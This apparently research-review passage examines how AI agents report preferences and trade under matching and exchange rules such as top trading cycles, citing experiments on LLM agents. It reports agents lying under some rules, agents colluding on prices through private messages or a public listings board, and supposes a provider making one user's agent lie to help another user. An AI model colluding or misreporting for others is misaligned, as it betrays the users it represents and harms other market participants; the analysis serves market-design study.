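Hoshino and colleagues compared the rules with free negotiation, in which applicants and schools exchanged messages for up to 30 rounds and could apply, accept or refuse. In one version a program paired them at random each round, and in the other applicants chose whom to contact.

Deferred acceptance should produce stable results, meaning that no applicant and school would both prefer each other to the matches they got. It did so in at least 86% of trials in every setting, while random pairing never did so in more than 60%. When applicants chose their partners, the share of stable results was mostly below 70% but varied widely, and in three settings nearly every result was stable.

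Random serial dictatorship gave efficient results at least 99% of the time, compared with at most 46% for random pairing. TTC generally beat bargaining too. With one set of preferences, however, GPT-5.2 agents that chose their own partners reached efficient results in 84% to 93% of trials. They sometimes did better than agents under TTC, because some of the agents under TTC lied. A good rule therefore loses part of its advantage if the agents don't realise that they can be honest.

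### Obviously strategyproof rules

Honesty can look risky even under a strategyproof rule. In 2017, the economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard called obvious strategyproofness. It requires that whenever a participant could depart from honesty, the worst result of staying honest is at least as good as the best result of departing from it. Participants can then see that honesty is best without working out what the others might do.

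In a second-price auction, for example, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose an item is worth $30 to a bidder. Bidding $25 instead of $30 never lowers the price, and it loses the item if the highest rival bid is between $25 and $30. Honest bidding is therefore best, but this isn't obvious in Li's sense, because the worst result of bidding $30 (winning nothing) is worse than the best result of bidding $25 (winning the item almost free).

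A clock auction can apply the same rule step by step. The price rises, bidders drop out, and the last one left pays the price at which the previous one quit. Suppose the price is $20 and a bidder values the item at $30. Quitting now gets the bidder nothing, and staying in with a plan to quit at $30 can't do worse. The bidder can see this without thinking about what rivals will do.

In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) tested whether this helps AI agents. They chose four older models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, because these models still make mistakes. Three agents bid for an item worth between $0 and $49 to each of them.

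| Model | Average error, sealed bids | Average error, clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

All four models bid too low on average, and all four did better with the clock.

People also do better with a clock, but their mistakes differ from the models'. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compared five models with human results reconstructed from the summary figures in published experiments. In second-price auctions, 67% of human bids were above the bidder's true value and only 6% were below it. When GPT-4o made an error, it bid too low 81% of the time. In another version of the auction, the clock cut the average error from about 9% of the correct bid to 4% for people, and from 11% to 1% for GPT-4o.

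TTC is not obviously strategyproof. Suppose A, B and C own items a, b and c, and A likes b best, then c, then a. If A is honest and B and C want each other's items most, A keeps a. If A claims to like c best and C wants a most, A gets c. The worst result of honesty is therefore worse for A than the best result of lying, even though the lie never gets A a better item for any given pair of reports from B and C.

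Asking one question at a time would not solve this. At some point, the clearing house has to ask someone a question whose answer depends on which of the other two items they like best. The first person asked such a question is in A's position, because the others have not yet revealed what they want. The lottery for turns avoids this problem if people choose in person, because they immediately get whatever they pick.

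This might explain why the agents were more honest under random serial dictatorship than under TTC. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because deferred acceptance isn't obviously strategyproof in general either, and the agents were nearly always honest under it.

Zhu and colleagues also tested a step-by-step version of deferred acceptance in a market with four students and four schools, where the schools' priorities allow an obviously strategyproof version. Students had to say whether a particular school was their favourite among those left. GPT-4o and Gemini made no mistakes, Gemma made 3 in 210 decisions, and Claude made 16 in 194. A wrong answer to one question is a different kind of error from a misordered ranking, so these figures can't be used to judge whether the questions worked better than full rankings.

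### One reassuring sentence

Changing the wording of the rules can help as much as changing the procedure. Under ordinary deferred acceptance, the four models put 4.2% of all pairs of schools in the wrong order. When Zhu and colleagues added a short explanation of why honesty is safe, including the phrase "Rejections only redirect, never eliminate," the error rate fell to 0.2%.

A similar note to bidders in the sealed second-price auction, explaining that their bid decides whether they win but not what they pay, cut the average size of their errors from $3.20 to $1.95. Describing the two possible results, winning and paying the second-highest bid or losing and paying nothing, cut it to $1.29. The evidence for these improvements in the auction is weaker, because they fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance after correcting for all twenty prompts compared.

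An exchange that uses TTC could explain to agents that asking for an item they can't get will never make them lose one they could have had. Nobody has tested such an explanation with TTC, but trying it would take very little effort.

In the experiment by Hoshino and colleagues, the agents sometimes named the rule and said that honesty was the best strategy, although the prompt mentioned neither. They had presumably learned this from published texts. Agents may therefore be more likely to report truthfully under a well-known rule than under a new one, especially if the clearing house tells them the rule's name.

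### Prompts that made agents less honest

More thinking did not always help. Zhu and colleagues tried several prompts that sound like sensible advice, and most of them made the rankings under deferred acceptance worse:

| Added prompt | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|
| None | 4.2% |
| Consider which school comes next after a rejection | 7.8% |
| Plan for two rejections | 5.1% |
| Consider what the other students will do | 5.1% |
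| Consider what the others expect you to do | 9.1% |
| Be averse to risk | About 19% |

The effect varied between models. When the prompt asked about other students' expectations, Gemma's error rate rose from 2.6% to 14.3%, while Gemini's fell slightly. Zhu and colleagues suspect that such prompts lead models to look for a clever strategy when none is needed.

The warning about risk matters most for delegated agents. Even if a clearing house describes its rule clearly, a principal can still tell the agent to play it safe. In the sealed auction, a cautious persona increased the average error from $3.20 to $4.71, and a risk-seeking persona made Claude bid $8.40 too much on average. Neither persona should have changed the bids, because the honest bid is best whatever the bidder's attitude to risk. A principal who asks only for caution may therefore get a false report.

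### Can a clearing house trust the agent's explanation?

Each bidder in the auctions wrote a short plan before it bid. When a plan named an amount, the bid almost always matched it.

But the plans were a poor guide to whether a prompt had worked. The note about payment improved the bids, yet none of the 600 plans written after it repeated its point. Another prompt, which told bidders to consider the worst case, raised the share of plans that mentioned it from 2% to 43% but did not noticeably improve the bids. A clearing house that wants to know whether agents report honestly should therefore compare their reports with known preferences in a trial run, not just ask them to explain the rule.

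The plans also help separate mistakes from strategy. The most common plan was to bid just below the item's value to keep a profit margin. This makes sense in a first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid, but it is a mistake in a second-price auction. GPT-4o followed this plan in first-, second- and third-price auctions, bidding between 82% and 88% of the item's value each time. An agent responding to the payment rule would have changed its bids.

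By this test, most lies under the Boston rule look strategic, because they were much more common than under the other rules and usually helped the agent. Under TTC, an agent can't get a better place by lying, so its lies must be mistakes if it cares only about its own place. Agents might have carried over a habit from other matching rules, as GPT-4o did in auctions. Both the TTC and Boston prompts used the word "applications".

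### Will stronger models lie only when it pays?

In auctions, more capable models already come close to reporting truthfully when honesty is their best strategy. In the main test by Shah and colleagues, GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, missed the honest bid in second-price auctions by 0.2% on average. In a first-price auction with three bidders, the best bid is two thirds of the item's value, and GPT-5-mini missed that by less than 0.1%. GPT-4o was off by 9% and 28% in the same two auctions. GPT-5-mini bid low when that was the better strategy, which isn't deceitful in a first-price auction but takes the same skill as a profitable misreport.

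GPT-5-mini did worse when the item had the same unknown value for everyone and each bidder had only a rough estimate of it. In that case, it was off by 15% to 30%. It also failed to complete the clock auction because it stated the best strategy at once and didn't answer the questions at each price, so the researchers recorded no bids. A step-by-step procedure designed to help weaker agents could therefore fail with a stronger one.

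In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues tested four more capable models, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. With the standard description of the second-price auction, their average error was only three cents, which left nothing for helpful prompts to correct. The researchers then reworded the description, using a "price to win" equal to the highest rival bid. Claude Sonnet 5 went from perfectly honest bids to an average error of $8.70. In many of its plans, it correctly calculated the best bid for a first-price auction, although the auction was still second-price. Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rose from $0.12 to $2.24, and the two GPT-5 models were unaffected.

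Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is also one of the two models that Hoshino and colleagues tested, was almost perfectly honest in a standard second-price auction but lied fairly often under TTC. Honesty under one strategyproof rule therefore does not guarantee honesty under another. The prompts and versions differed, but a clearing house should still test the models its participants use with its own rule and wording.

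Stronger models will probably make fewer mistakes under top trading cycles (TTC). That experiment tested GPT-5.2 with its reasoning mode off, and none of the three studies tested the best models of late 2026. A current agent that can run code could try all 120 possible rankings of five schools and confirm that none gives a better result than the true ranking.

The same search would make EADA less safe. E's lie is hard to find by reasoning in words, but a program that knew the other rankings would find it almost instantly. Stronger agents would therefore probably tell the truth less often than the 87% rate seen under EADA.

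### From school places to owned items

In the experiment's version of TTC, an applicant may have top priority at several schools or at none, and has to understand how those priorities can be traded. In an exchange where each agent brings one item it owns, an agent only has to know that it can always keep that item, which may make it easier to recognise that honesty is its best strategy.

Ownership could also cause new errors. When Zhu and colleagues gave bidders an initial sum and described payments as deductions from it, average underbidding rose from $2.67 to $3.40. A similar description increased errors in school rankings. People often overvalue what they own, and a model that has learned this bias might rank its own item too high and miss a good trade.

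Exchange cycles with a cap are the bigger concern. Under the capped rule described earlier, B got its first choice instead of its second by declaring A's item unacceptable. That lie is about as simple as the ones agents found under the Boston rule, so agents that knew the others' rankings would probably find it too. Agents that did not know the rankings would have to guess when lying was worth the risk, and a wrong guess could leave them without a trade.

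## How much misreporting comes from agents not knowing what their users want?

Agents not knowing what their users want probably causes a lot of misreporting, at least when an agent knows its user only from a short chat. Nobody seems to have measured how many false reports come from misunderstanding and how many from strategy. But in a trial at Anthropic, agents that had every reason to serve their users still put 39% of pairs of books in the wrong order. The experiments described so far avoided this problem because the researchers told each agent what to want, whereas a real delegated agent has to find out from its user.

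Strategyproofness guarantees that an agent can't do better than report its user's true ranking, but it doesn't help the agent learn that ranking. If the agent honestly reports a ranking that is wrong, the clearing house treats it as correct. Individual rationality has the same weakness. TTC never gives people an item that ranks below their own in the report, but if an agent wrongly ranks its user's own book last, the user may end up with something they like less than the book they brought.

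### Books traded after a five-minute chat

In Project Swap, which Anthropic published in September 2026, employees in six offices each brought a book to give away. Each talked with Claude for about five minutes about what they like to read, and a Claude agent then pitched and haggled for them on an open trading floor. Participants also ranked ten books themselves so that Anthropic could check how well the agents understood their tastes.

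The agents' rankings matched their users' on 61% of pairs of books. Ten books make 45 pairs, so a typical agent ordered about 27 correctly, compared with 22 or 23 by guessing. Anthropic calls the result surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but agents with rankings this inaccurate could still make many bad trades. If users' liking for books and agents' estimates of it jointly follow a bell curve with correlation r, the share of matching pairs is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, so 61% means a correlation of about 0.34. On average, the user's liking for the book their agent ranked first would then be only about a third of the way from their liking for a random book to their liking for their real favourite.

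Anthropic found that the market fell short mostly because agents knew too little about their users. The agents traded well with the information they had. When the researchers reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, the choice of model affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did.

These agents found trades by haggling, so applying the result to exchange cycles is an inference. A clearing house would replace the haggling but would still use the same imperfect rankings.

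### How one mistake spreads around a ring

Suppose Dana brings a thriller, Eli a history and Fay a cookbook. Dana likes the history best, then the cookbook, then her own thriller. Eli wants the cookbook and would otherwise keep his history. Fay likes the thriller best, then the history, then her own cookbook. If all three agents report correctly, TTC carries out a three-way cycle and everyone gets their first choice.

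Suppose Dana mentions in her chat that she loves reading about food, so her agent mistakenly ranks the cookbook above the history. Dana and Fay then point to each other and swap, and Eli is left out. If the agent had mistakenly ranked Dana's own thriller first, it would have hurt Fay instead.

| Dana's agent ranks first | Dana receives | Eli receives | Fay receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| History (correct) | History (first choice) | Cookbook (first choice) | Thriller (first choice) |
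| Cookbook | Cookbook (second choice) | History (own book) | Thriller (first choice) |
| Thriller | Thriller (own book) | Cookbook (first choice) | History (second choice) |

Eli's agent did nothing wrong in the second row, and a better agent could not have protected him.

TTC with one item each is group strategyproof, so Dana's agent can't hurt anyone else by misreporting her preferences without also hurting Dana. This gives the agent's provider some reason to prevent such mistakes. But Dana might like the history and the cookbook almost equally, in which case she loses very little while Eli is left with the book he brought.

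A cycle with more agents is also more likely to include one that is wrong about its user's preferences. Suppose a three-way cycle depends on each agent knowing which of the other two books its user prefers. If each agent is right 61% of the time, independently of the others, all three are right only about 23% of the time.

### Turning a paragraph into preferences

In *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025) tested whether a written paragraph could give a language model enough information about someone's tastes. They recruited 781 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant wrote advice to an imaginary friend who would be choosing Prolific tasks for them, including what to avoid. Participants then ranked 50 tasks that differed in pay, length and content.

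The model turned each description into utilities, numbers that show how much a person likes each task as well as the order. It worked as follows:

1. The task that the participant had ranked first got a utility of 1.
2. The model picked the task that seemed to fit the description worst, which got a utility of 0.
3. For every other task, the model imagined a choice between that task for certain and a lottery. The lottery gave the favourite task with probability p and the worst task otherwise.
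4. The model estimated the p at which the participant wouldn't mind which they got, and that became the task's utility.

For example, someone who would accept a puzzle task in place of a 70% chance of their favourite task has a utility of 0.7 for the puzzle.

Unlike a fixed ranking, a description also covers items the user has never seen, which would be useful in an exchange where items come and go. One participant wrote that they wanted to avoid anything about animals after a task had shown them upsetting material. A model could apply that preference to a task posted the following week.

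The model's rankings were much closer to people's own than random rankings would have been, even without counting each person's favourite, which the model already knew. The model's and participants' rankings still disagreed on many pairs, perhaps partly because participants hadn't finished sorting. The tasks started in random order, and most people moved their favourites to the top and left many of the others where they were. Fully sorting a random list of 50 takes at least 39 moves on average, but participants' final lists were only about 19 moves from where they started. People who moved more tasks tended to agree more with the model. MBA students also left their rankings unfinished, even though they had only 31 course projects to rank and their own semester's work was at stake.

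An unfinished ranking may still be good enough for TTC, which ignores everything below the item a person receives. When Rusak and colleagues simulated the lottery for turns, more than 90% of people got one of their top 15 tasks. An agent with time for only a few questions should therefore ask about the items near the top that its user could realistically get.

Two days later, 704 of the participants came back and chose between two or three tasks, without knowing how the researchers had picked them. One came from the lottery for turns, using the participant's own ranking. Another came from a simulated market in which people used equal budgets of artificial money to buy chances at tasks, based on the model's utilities. The last was the single task the participant had applied for, if they had won it. Participants tended to prefer the result of the lottery or the market when many people wanted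 the same tasks, and that of the single application when their tastes rarely overlapped, which often got them their favourite.

So the model's utilities were good enough to produce assignments that people wanted. The experiment does not show that the utilities were better than people's own rankings, because the market and the lottery used different rules as well as different information. Nobody owned a task beforehand, so the model never had to estimate whether someone would rather keep what they had.

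### Telling error from strategy

A clearing house receives only the submitted ranking, which looks the same whether the agent lied or misunderstood its user. A gain from misreporting does not prove intent either. Under the capped rule described earlier, B gained by declaring A's item unacceptable, and would have gained just as much if its agent had done so by mistake.

A trial run could separate the causes. The clearing house would ask each user for a ranking, ask the agent what it thinks the user wants before telling it the clearing rule, and then collect the agent's report as usual. Suppose Dana ranks the history first. If her agent ranks the cookbook first both before and after it learns the rule, it has misunderstood her. If it ranks the history first and then submits the cookbook first, it knew what she wanted and changed the report because of the rule. Under TTC that change is a mistake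 about the rule, but under a capped rule it may be strategic. The test would fail if an agent expected the comparison and made its first answer match a lie it already planned to tell.

The clearing house could also compare misreporting under different rules, the same test that made lies under the Boston rule look strategic. Misunderstandings should be about equally common under any rule, because the chat with the user is the same. If agents misreported their users' first choice 40% of the time under TTC and 55% under a capped rule, the extra 15 percentage points would probably be strategic.

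That comparison works for groups of agents, but it can't show why a particular agent filed a false ranking. Fining every false ranking would therefore also punish honest agents, especially those whose users had told them little.

Asking users to approve their agents' rankings may not catch many mistakes. In a trial reported in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with an AI coding agent. The researchers chose at random which option the agent would favour, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time. People may know their taste in books better than they know how to handle ambiguous data, so they might correct an agent more often in an exchange. But Dana could easily approve a list with the cookbook on top, because she does like food writing.

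It would be safer to ask her to choose between the history and the cookbook without showing her the agent's ranking. The follow-up with the Prolific workers used small, blind choices like this. But each question takes effort, and some users will prefer a few mistakes to answering many questions. Shahidi and colleagues expect demand for agents to depend on how users weigh better decisions against less effort.

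### Does a strategyproof rule shrink a stronger model's advantage?

A strategyproof rule should remove the advantage of bargaining better, but an agent that understands its user better should still have an advantage. Anthropic's Project Deal, published in April 2026, mainly measured the bargaining advantage.

Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents, each with $100 to spend, then posted listings and haggled without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods in person.

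Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market for comparison. In two of the four versions, including the real one, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

People represented by Opus completed about two more deals on average than people represented by Haiku. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did, and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

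The users did not seem to notice. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. A few dollars may not have mattered much to them. Even so, users who can't tell that their agent is doing badly are unlikely to replace it.

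Telling an agent to bargain hard did not make up for a weaker model. Sellers who told their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more per item, but almost all of the difference came from the higher asking prices they had given in their interviews. After accounting for those prices, Anthropic found no statistically significant effect of aggressive instructions on sale prices. Buyers who gave aggressive instructions did not pay less.

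Both models worked from the same interviews, so Opus's advantage came mostly from how it traded. TTC has no prices to negotiate, so it should remove most of that advantage, provided the weaker model recognises that reporting truthfully is safe. Under a capped rule, a stronger model could still find profitable lies.

The other advantage would remain under any rule that relies on rankings. Suppose one agent correctly predicts which of two books its user prefers 80% of the time, and another does so 61% of the time. If both users can get either book, the first user is more likely to get the one they prefer, even if both agents are honest. Users might find this gap even harder to notice than a bad price, because they may never learn which other items they could have had.

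A stronger model also can't report information it hasn't been given. In the real version of Project Deal, where every agent ran on Opus, one employee's agent judged his taste very well but bought him exactly the same snowboard he already owned, because it didn't know he had it.

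## Can agents gain by colluding?

If each agent brings one item to a top trading cycles (TTC) exchange with no cap on cycle length, a group of agents can't all get better items by colluding. But one agent can gain with another's help, and the helper may lose nothing or may want a payment. If cycle length is capped, every member of a colluding group can gain. AI agents have colluded readily in experiments where they set prices repeatedly, but applying those results to a one-time exchange without prices is an inference.

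### What group strategyproofness guarantees

A rule is group strategyproof if no group can misreport together so that at least one member gains and none loses. A weaker version rules out only joint misreports that benefit every member. In 1984, C. G. Bird argued that TTC meets both standards when everyone owns one item and nobody's ranking has ties. In *Group Incentive Compatibility in a Market with Indivisible Goods*, Sandholtz and Tai (2024) found and corrected a mistake in Bird's proof.

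The weaker version follows from the earlier argument for a single participant. If everyone were honest, some member of the group would be the first to leave. The cycles that clear before then contain nobody from the group, so the group's lies can't break them up, and that member can't gain.

A member of a colluding group who leaves the exchange later can gain only if another member accepts a worse item. Suppose A likes b best, B likes c best and then a, C likes a best and then d, and D likes c best and then its own d. If everyone is honest, A, B and C trade in a ring and D keeps d. If B claims to like a best, A and B swap instead. C can no longer get a, so C swaps with D. D gains, but B gets its second choice instead of its first.

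Sandholtz and Tai proved that at least one member of the group always loses in this way. To free an item for D, a member has to break an earlier cycle by taking a different item that was still available in that round. By reporting honestly, that member would have received the best of those items. Bird had assumed that the member must ask for an item from a later cycle, but B breaks the cycle by asking for an item inside it.

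If B liked a and c equally, B could help D without ending up worse off. *Top Trading Cycles with Indifferences under Matroid Constraints* (2026) reports that when rankings can have ties, no efficient rule is fully group strategyproof, even if each agent has only one item. An efficient rule can still satisfy the weaker version. Ties could be common among AI agents, for example if they score items from 1 to 10.

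TTC still does better than other rules. *Obvious Group Manipulations and Top Trading Cycles* (Doi, Ikeda and Nakamura, 2026) considers lies that improve a group's best or worst possible result, which even a group that poorly understands the rule could recognise as worthwhile. It proves that TTC is the only individually rational rule that prevents such lies and never leaves two people wanting to swap what they received. The proof assumes no ties in preferences and no cap on cycle length.

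### Paying for a lie

Group strategyproofness does not account for payments between members. In the example, suppose c is worth $30 to B and a is worth $25, and D would pay up to $20 to have c instead of d. If D pays B $10 to lie, B gains a net $5 and D gains a net $10. C is worse off because it gets d instead of a.

D's agent could offer an hour of machine time or a favour in another market instead of money, so banning cash inside the exchange would not prevent the deal.

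### Swapping items before the clearing

Participants can also change who owns what before they report. Suppose Rosa has a tent, Sam a bicycle, Tom a camera and Uma a kayak. Rosa wants the camera and Sam wants the kayak. Tom wants the bicycle and would otherwise keep his camera. Uma wants the bicycle most and the tent second.

| | Rosa receives | Sam receives | Tom receives | Uma receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
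| No private deal | Tent (her own) | Kayak (first choice) | Camera (his own) | Bicycle (first choice) |
| Rosa and Sam swap first | Camera (first choice) | Kayak (first choice) | Bicycle (first choice) | Tent (second choice) |

After the private swap, Rosa has the bicycle and trades it for Tom's camera, while Sam trades the tent for Uma's kayak. Rosa gains, Sam loses nothing and Uma does worse. Rosa and Sam could not have achieved this by reporting false rankings, because TTC is group strategyproof.

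TTC does prevent private swaps from which both people gain. *Endowments-swapping-proof house allocation* (Fujinaka and Wakayama, 2018) proves that it is the only individually rational and strategyproof rule that does so. The protection extends to larger groups and to any mixture of lies, swaps and withheld items, because the first member to leave can't get a better item whatever the group does. Rosa and Sam's deal is possible because only Rosa gains, so Sam needs some other reason to agree.

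A cap on cycle length removes this protection. In the earlier example with a cap of two, A likes b best, then c; B likes c best, then a; and C likes a best, then b. The clearing house swaps A and B, and C keeps c. If B and C swap privately first, B gets c, its first choice, and C gets b. The clearing house then swaps A and C, so all three get their first choice.

This deal hurts nobody and carries out the forbidden ring of three as two separate swaps. However, the swaps no longer happen at the same time, which may defeat the purpose of the cap. If A drops out, C could be left with b.

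Fujinaka and Wakayama (2024) proved in *Endowments-swapping-proofness in Housing Markets with Exchange Constraints* that no individually rational rule with a cap can prevent such deals. Suppose the cap is two. A most wants B's item, B most wants C's, and C most wants A's, but each would rather keep their own item than accept their second choice. No two-way swap is acceptable to both sides, so everyone keeps what they have. But if B and C first swap privately, B gets their first choice, and A and C each hold the item the other wants most. If the rule then swaps A and C, B and C have both gained from their deal. If it doesn't, A and C can gain by swapping privately.

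### Withholding items together

Two participants can gain by withholding items together even if neither could gain by withholding alone. In the four-pair kidney example, A and B can swap, but the clearing house chooses the ring of B, C and D because it produces three transplants. Suppose A and B are at different hospitals and neither hospital has any other pairs. If only B's hospital withholds its pair, B's patient gets no kidney. If both hospitals withhold their pairs and swap with each other, A's patient gets a kidney and B's patient gets the younger donor's kidney, which the doctors wanted. The patients in pairs C and D then get no kidneys.

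Small hospitals that can find each other can therefore do what a large hospital does in-house. Under uncapped TTC with one item each, such a group would have no reason to trade separately, because the allocation is in the core. But Coreno (2024) showed that when participants own several items, they can sometimes gain by hiding some of them under any rule that always chooses a core allocation.

### One party with several names

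A false-name report is one that a participant submits from an extra account while posing as somebody else. Such reports can defeat an otherwise strategyproof rule, such as the lottery for turns. With ten people and one account each, everybody has a 10% chance of choosing first. If one person opens nine more accounts, that person's chance rises to 10 in 19, or about 53%.

Todo and Conitzer (2013), in *False-name-proof Matching*, studied a less obvious trick in markets like school choice, where applicants trade their priorities under top trading cycles (TTC). Suppose Lee and Mia both prefer school X to school Y. Mia has priority over Lee at X, and Lee has priority over Mia at Y. If both are honest, Mia gets X and Lee gets Y.

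Lee now invents an applicant whose test scores give it the highest priority at X, and has it apply only to Y. TTC finds a cycle in which Lee and the invented applicant trade their priorities. Lee gets X, Mia gets nothing, and the place at Y is wasted on the invented applicant.

Lee could not do this if the clearing house checked test scores. Todo and Conitzer proved that when people can understate their qualifications but not inflate them, TTC is safe from false names, even if people may take a place won by any of their accounts. Deferred acceptance remains safe even if people can invent qualifications, but TTC is then safe only when the schools' priorities are similar enough to leave no such trades.

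In an exchange of owned items, an account with nothing to offer can't join a cycle under TTC, because nobody points to it. Fujita and colleagues showed that under augmented TTC, an agent that divides several items among accounts gains nothing it couldn't gain by submitting a false ranking. An account could also offer an item that doesn't exist, but the clearing house can prevent this by taking custody of every item first.

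### What becomes cheaper for software agents?

Economists have often treated collusion by large groups as impractical. Fujinaka and Wakayama consider only pairs, arguing that large groups would struggle to cooperate. Coreno and Feng note that a group planning a complicated private exchange would need detailed information about its members' preferences and a way to coordinate.

AI agents that can message each other could share this information in seconds. A market of 1,000 participants has 499,500 possible pairs. An agent that knew all the rankings could test a private swap between every pair in about eight minutes if each run of TTC took a thousandth of a second. It would still have to trust the rankings other agents gave it.

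| Form of collusion | What gets cheaper for AI agents | What still limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Paying another agent to lie | Finding a helper and agreeing on a price | Making sure that both sides keep the deal |
| Swapping items beforehand | Searching for useful swaps and arranging them | Physical delivery, and the risk of being left with an unwanted item |
| Withholding items together | Finding partners outside the pool | Each partner must have something the other wants |
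| Using false names | Opening accounts and running many of them | Identity checks, and the need for each account to own an item |

Copying an agent doesn't create another item to trade, such as a kidney or bicycle, so copies add little unless the exchange's rule gives something to every account. The copies could still search for partners in parallel.

Lying for payment remains risky for B in a one-time exchange, because B has to lie before D receives anything and D may then refuse to pay. An escrow program, which holds the payment until D gets the item, would remove that risk. A private swap of digital goods is easier to secure because both items can change hands at once.

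### When many agents run on one model

Agents that run on the same model act as a single multi-item participant if someone weighs one user's result against another's and can make the agents act accordingly. A provider would do this if it told its agents to satisfy as many of its customers as possible. If Rosa and Sam both used that provider, it could arrange their swap without paying Sam anything. It could also make B's agent lie to help D, which would betray B's user.

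The agents could form such a group without their provider if they exchanged messages and agreed to help each other. A clearing house could test for this by changing Rosa's wishes while keeping Sam's fixed. If Sam's agent then reports or trades differently in ways that help Rosa but not Sam, the two agents are probably coordinating. If each agent acts only for its own user, they are behaving alike but not coordinating.

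Behaving alike can still do harm. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents on the same model that started building a game at the same time. Eighteen of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the others but all do worse if everyone does it, agents that could talk to each other still settled on the same strategy and all betrayed each other at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

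The same thing could happen in a capped exchange. With a cap of two and the preferences of A, B and C described above, B gains if it alone declares its second choice unacceptable. If all three agents discover this lie and use it at once, no acceptable swap remains and nobody trades.

Shared mistakes about users' tastes could also stop trade. If every agent submits the same ranking, the owner of the top item keeps it, the owner of the next item keeps that, and so on. A model that attributes the same generic tastes to many users would hide the differences that make trade possible. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all run on Claude.

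### Collusion in pricing experiments

Anthropic also placed three to eight agents in a Bertrand pricing game, in which sellers of the same product compete on price. All had the same wholesale cost, and each was supposed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny.

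In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), agents that valued future profits raised prices by 57% when they ran on GPT-5-mini and by 22% when they ran on DeepSeek-R1. Prices dropped when agents valued only immediate profit. The agents were also sensitive to instructions to avoid collusion, unlike the simpler pricing algorithms that economists had studied before.

Using different models doesn't reliably prevent collusion. In the same study, a larger model and a smaller one became leader and follower, which could even strengthen the collusion. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) compared mixed and same-model pairs in a two-seller market. Mixing models did not reliably disrupt collusion, and similarity did not make same-model pairs collude more strongly. A shared model is therefore a poor indicator of collusion, at least in pricing.

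Agents that collude don't always profit from it. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) tested GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as sellers in double auctions. Sellers often made less profit overall in the sessions where they colluded more. They colluded more when they could message each other, and GPT-4.1 colluded more than Claude. Oversight could reduce collusion, but pressure to act urgently could sustain it.

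Some experiments also tell agents how to collude. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), the prompt told two bidders to signal cooperation with a low bid, match a partner who did the same, and punish one who didn't. Over ten rounds they learned to keep their bids low, with one dropping from 2 to 0.1 and the other dropping to 0.2. This shows that agents can carry out a collusive plan they are given, but it doesn't show that they would come up with one themselves.

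### Would they collude in a one-time exchange?

The pricing results probably don't carry over directly to a one-time exchange under uncapped TTC. Sellers all benefit from higher prices, and if a rival undercuts them, they can punish it in the next round. A single exchange has no next round, and no simple move, such as raising a price, helps every member of the group. At least one member must help without getting a better item, so the agents have to identify a helper and usually reward it. They could not do this by matching each other's behaviour, as the sellers did on the listings board.

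The finding that agents quickly make explicit agreements seems more relevant. *Colosseum* (2026) offers some evidence from cooperative tasks without prices. Most models tended to collude when they had a secret channel, but they often agreed on a plan in their messages and then didn't act on it. Hoshino and colleagues studied one-time reports without money, but they measured how truthful individual agents were, not whether groups planned lies together.

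Collusion is more likely under a capped rule, because B and C both gain immediately from a private swap and need neither payment nor a future round. It is also more likely when the same agents meet repeatedly. In a weekly exchange of machine time, B's agent could lie to help D this week without payment and expect D's agent to return the favour next week.

Researchers could easily run an experiment on the market with the tent and the bicycle. They could let Rosa's and Sam's agents talk before the clearing and count how often the agents find the swap. They could then repeat the test with a reward for Sam, and again with both agents instructed by the same provider.

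## Which one-round clearing rules keep reports honest, and how many trades do they lose?

Economists and computer scientists have designed several one-round rules for participants with many items. Each stops one kind of manipulation but leaves others possible. The rules that stop participants from hiding items guarantee only half to two thirds of the possible trades, although they may complete far more in practice. A rule that stops participants from rejecting parts of a finished plan loses at most about 1% of the possible trades. The evidence comes from proofs and simulated kidney pools, so applying it to AI agents is an inference.

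### In-house swaps first

In the line of seven pairs described earlier, one of the two hospitals could always gain by hiding pairs from a rule that maximizes transplants. Chen and de Raaij describe a strategyproof alternative for two participants, which allows only two-way swaps:

1. Find all the packings that contain as many in-house swaps as possible.
2. Choose the one with the most swaps in total.

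Hospital H has pairs 2, 3, 4 and 7, and hospital J has pairs 1, 5 and 6. H can swap pair 3 with either 2 or 4, and J can swap 5 with 6. The rule swaps 3 with 4, because that leaves pair 2 free to swap with pair 1. Each hospital gets three transplants.

Suppose H again hides pairs 2 and 3 and swaps them in-house. The rule still puts J's in-house swap first, so pairs 4 and 7 have no partner and H gets only two transplants.

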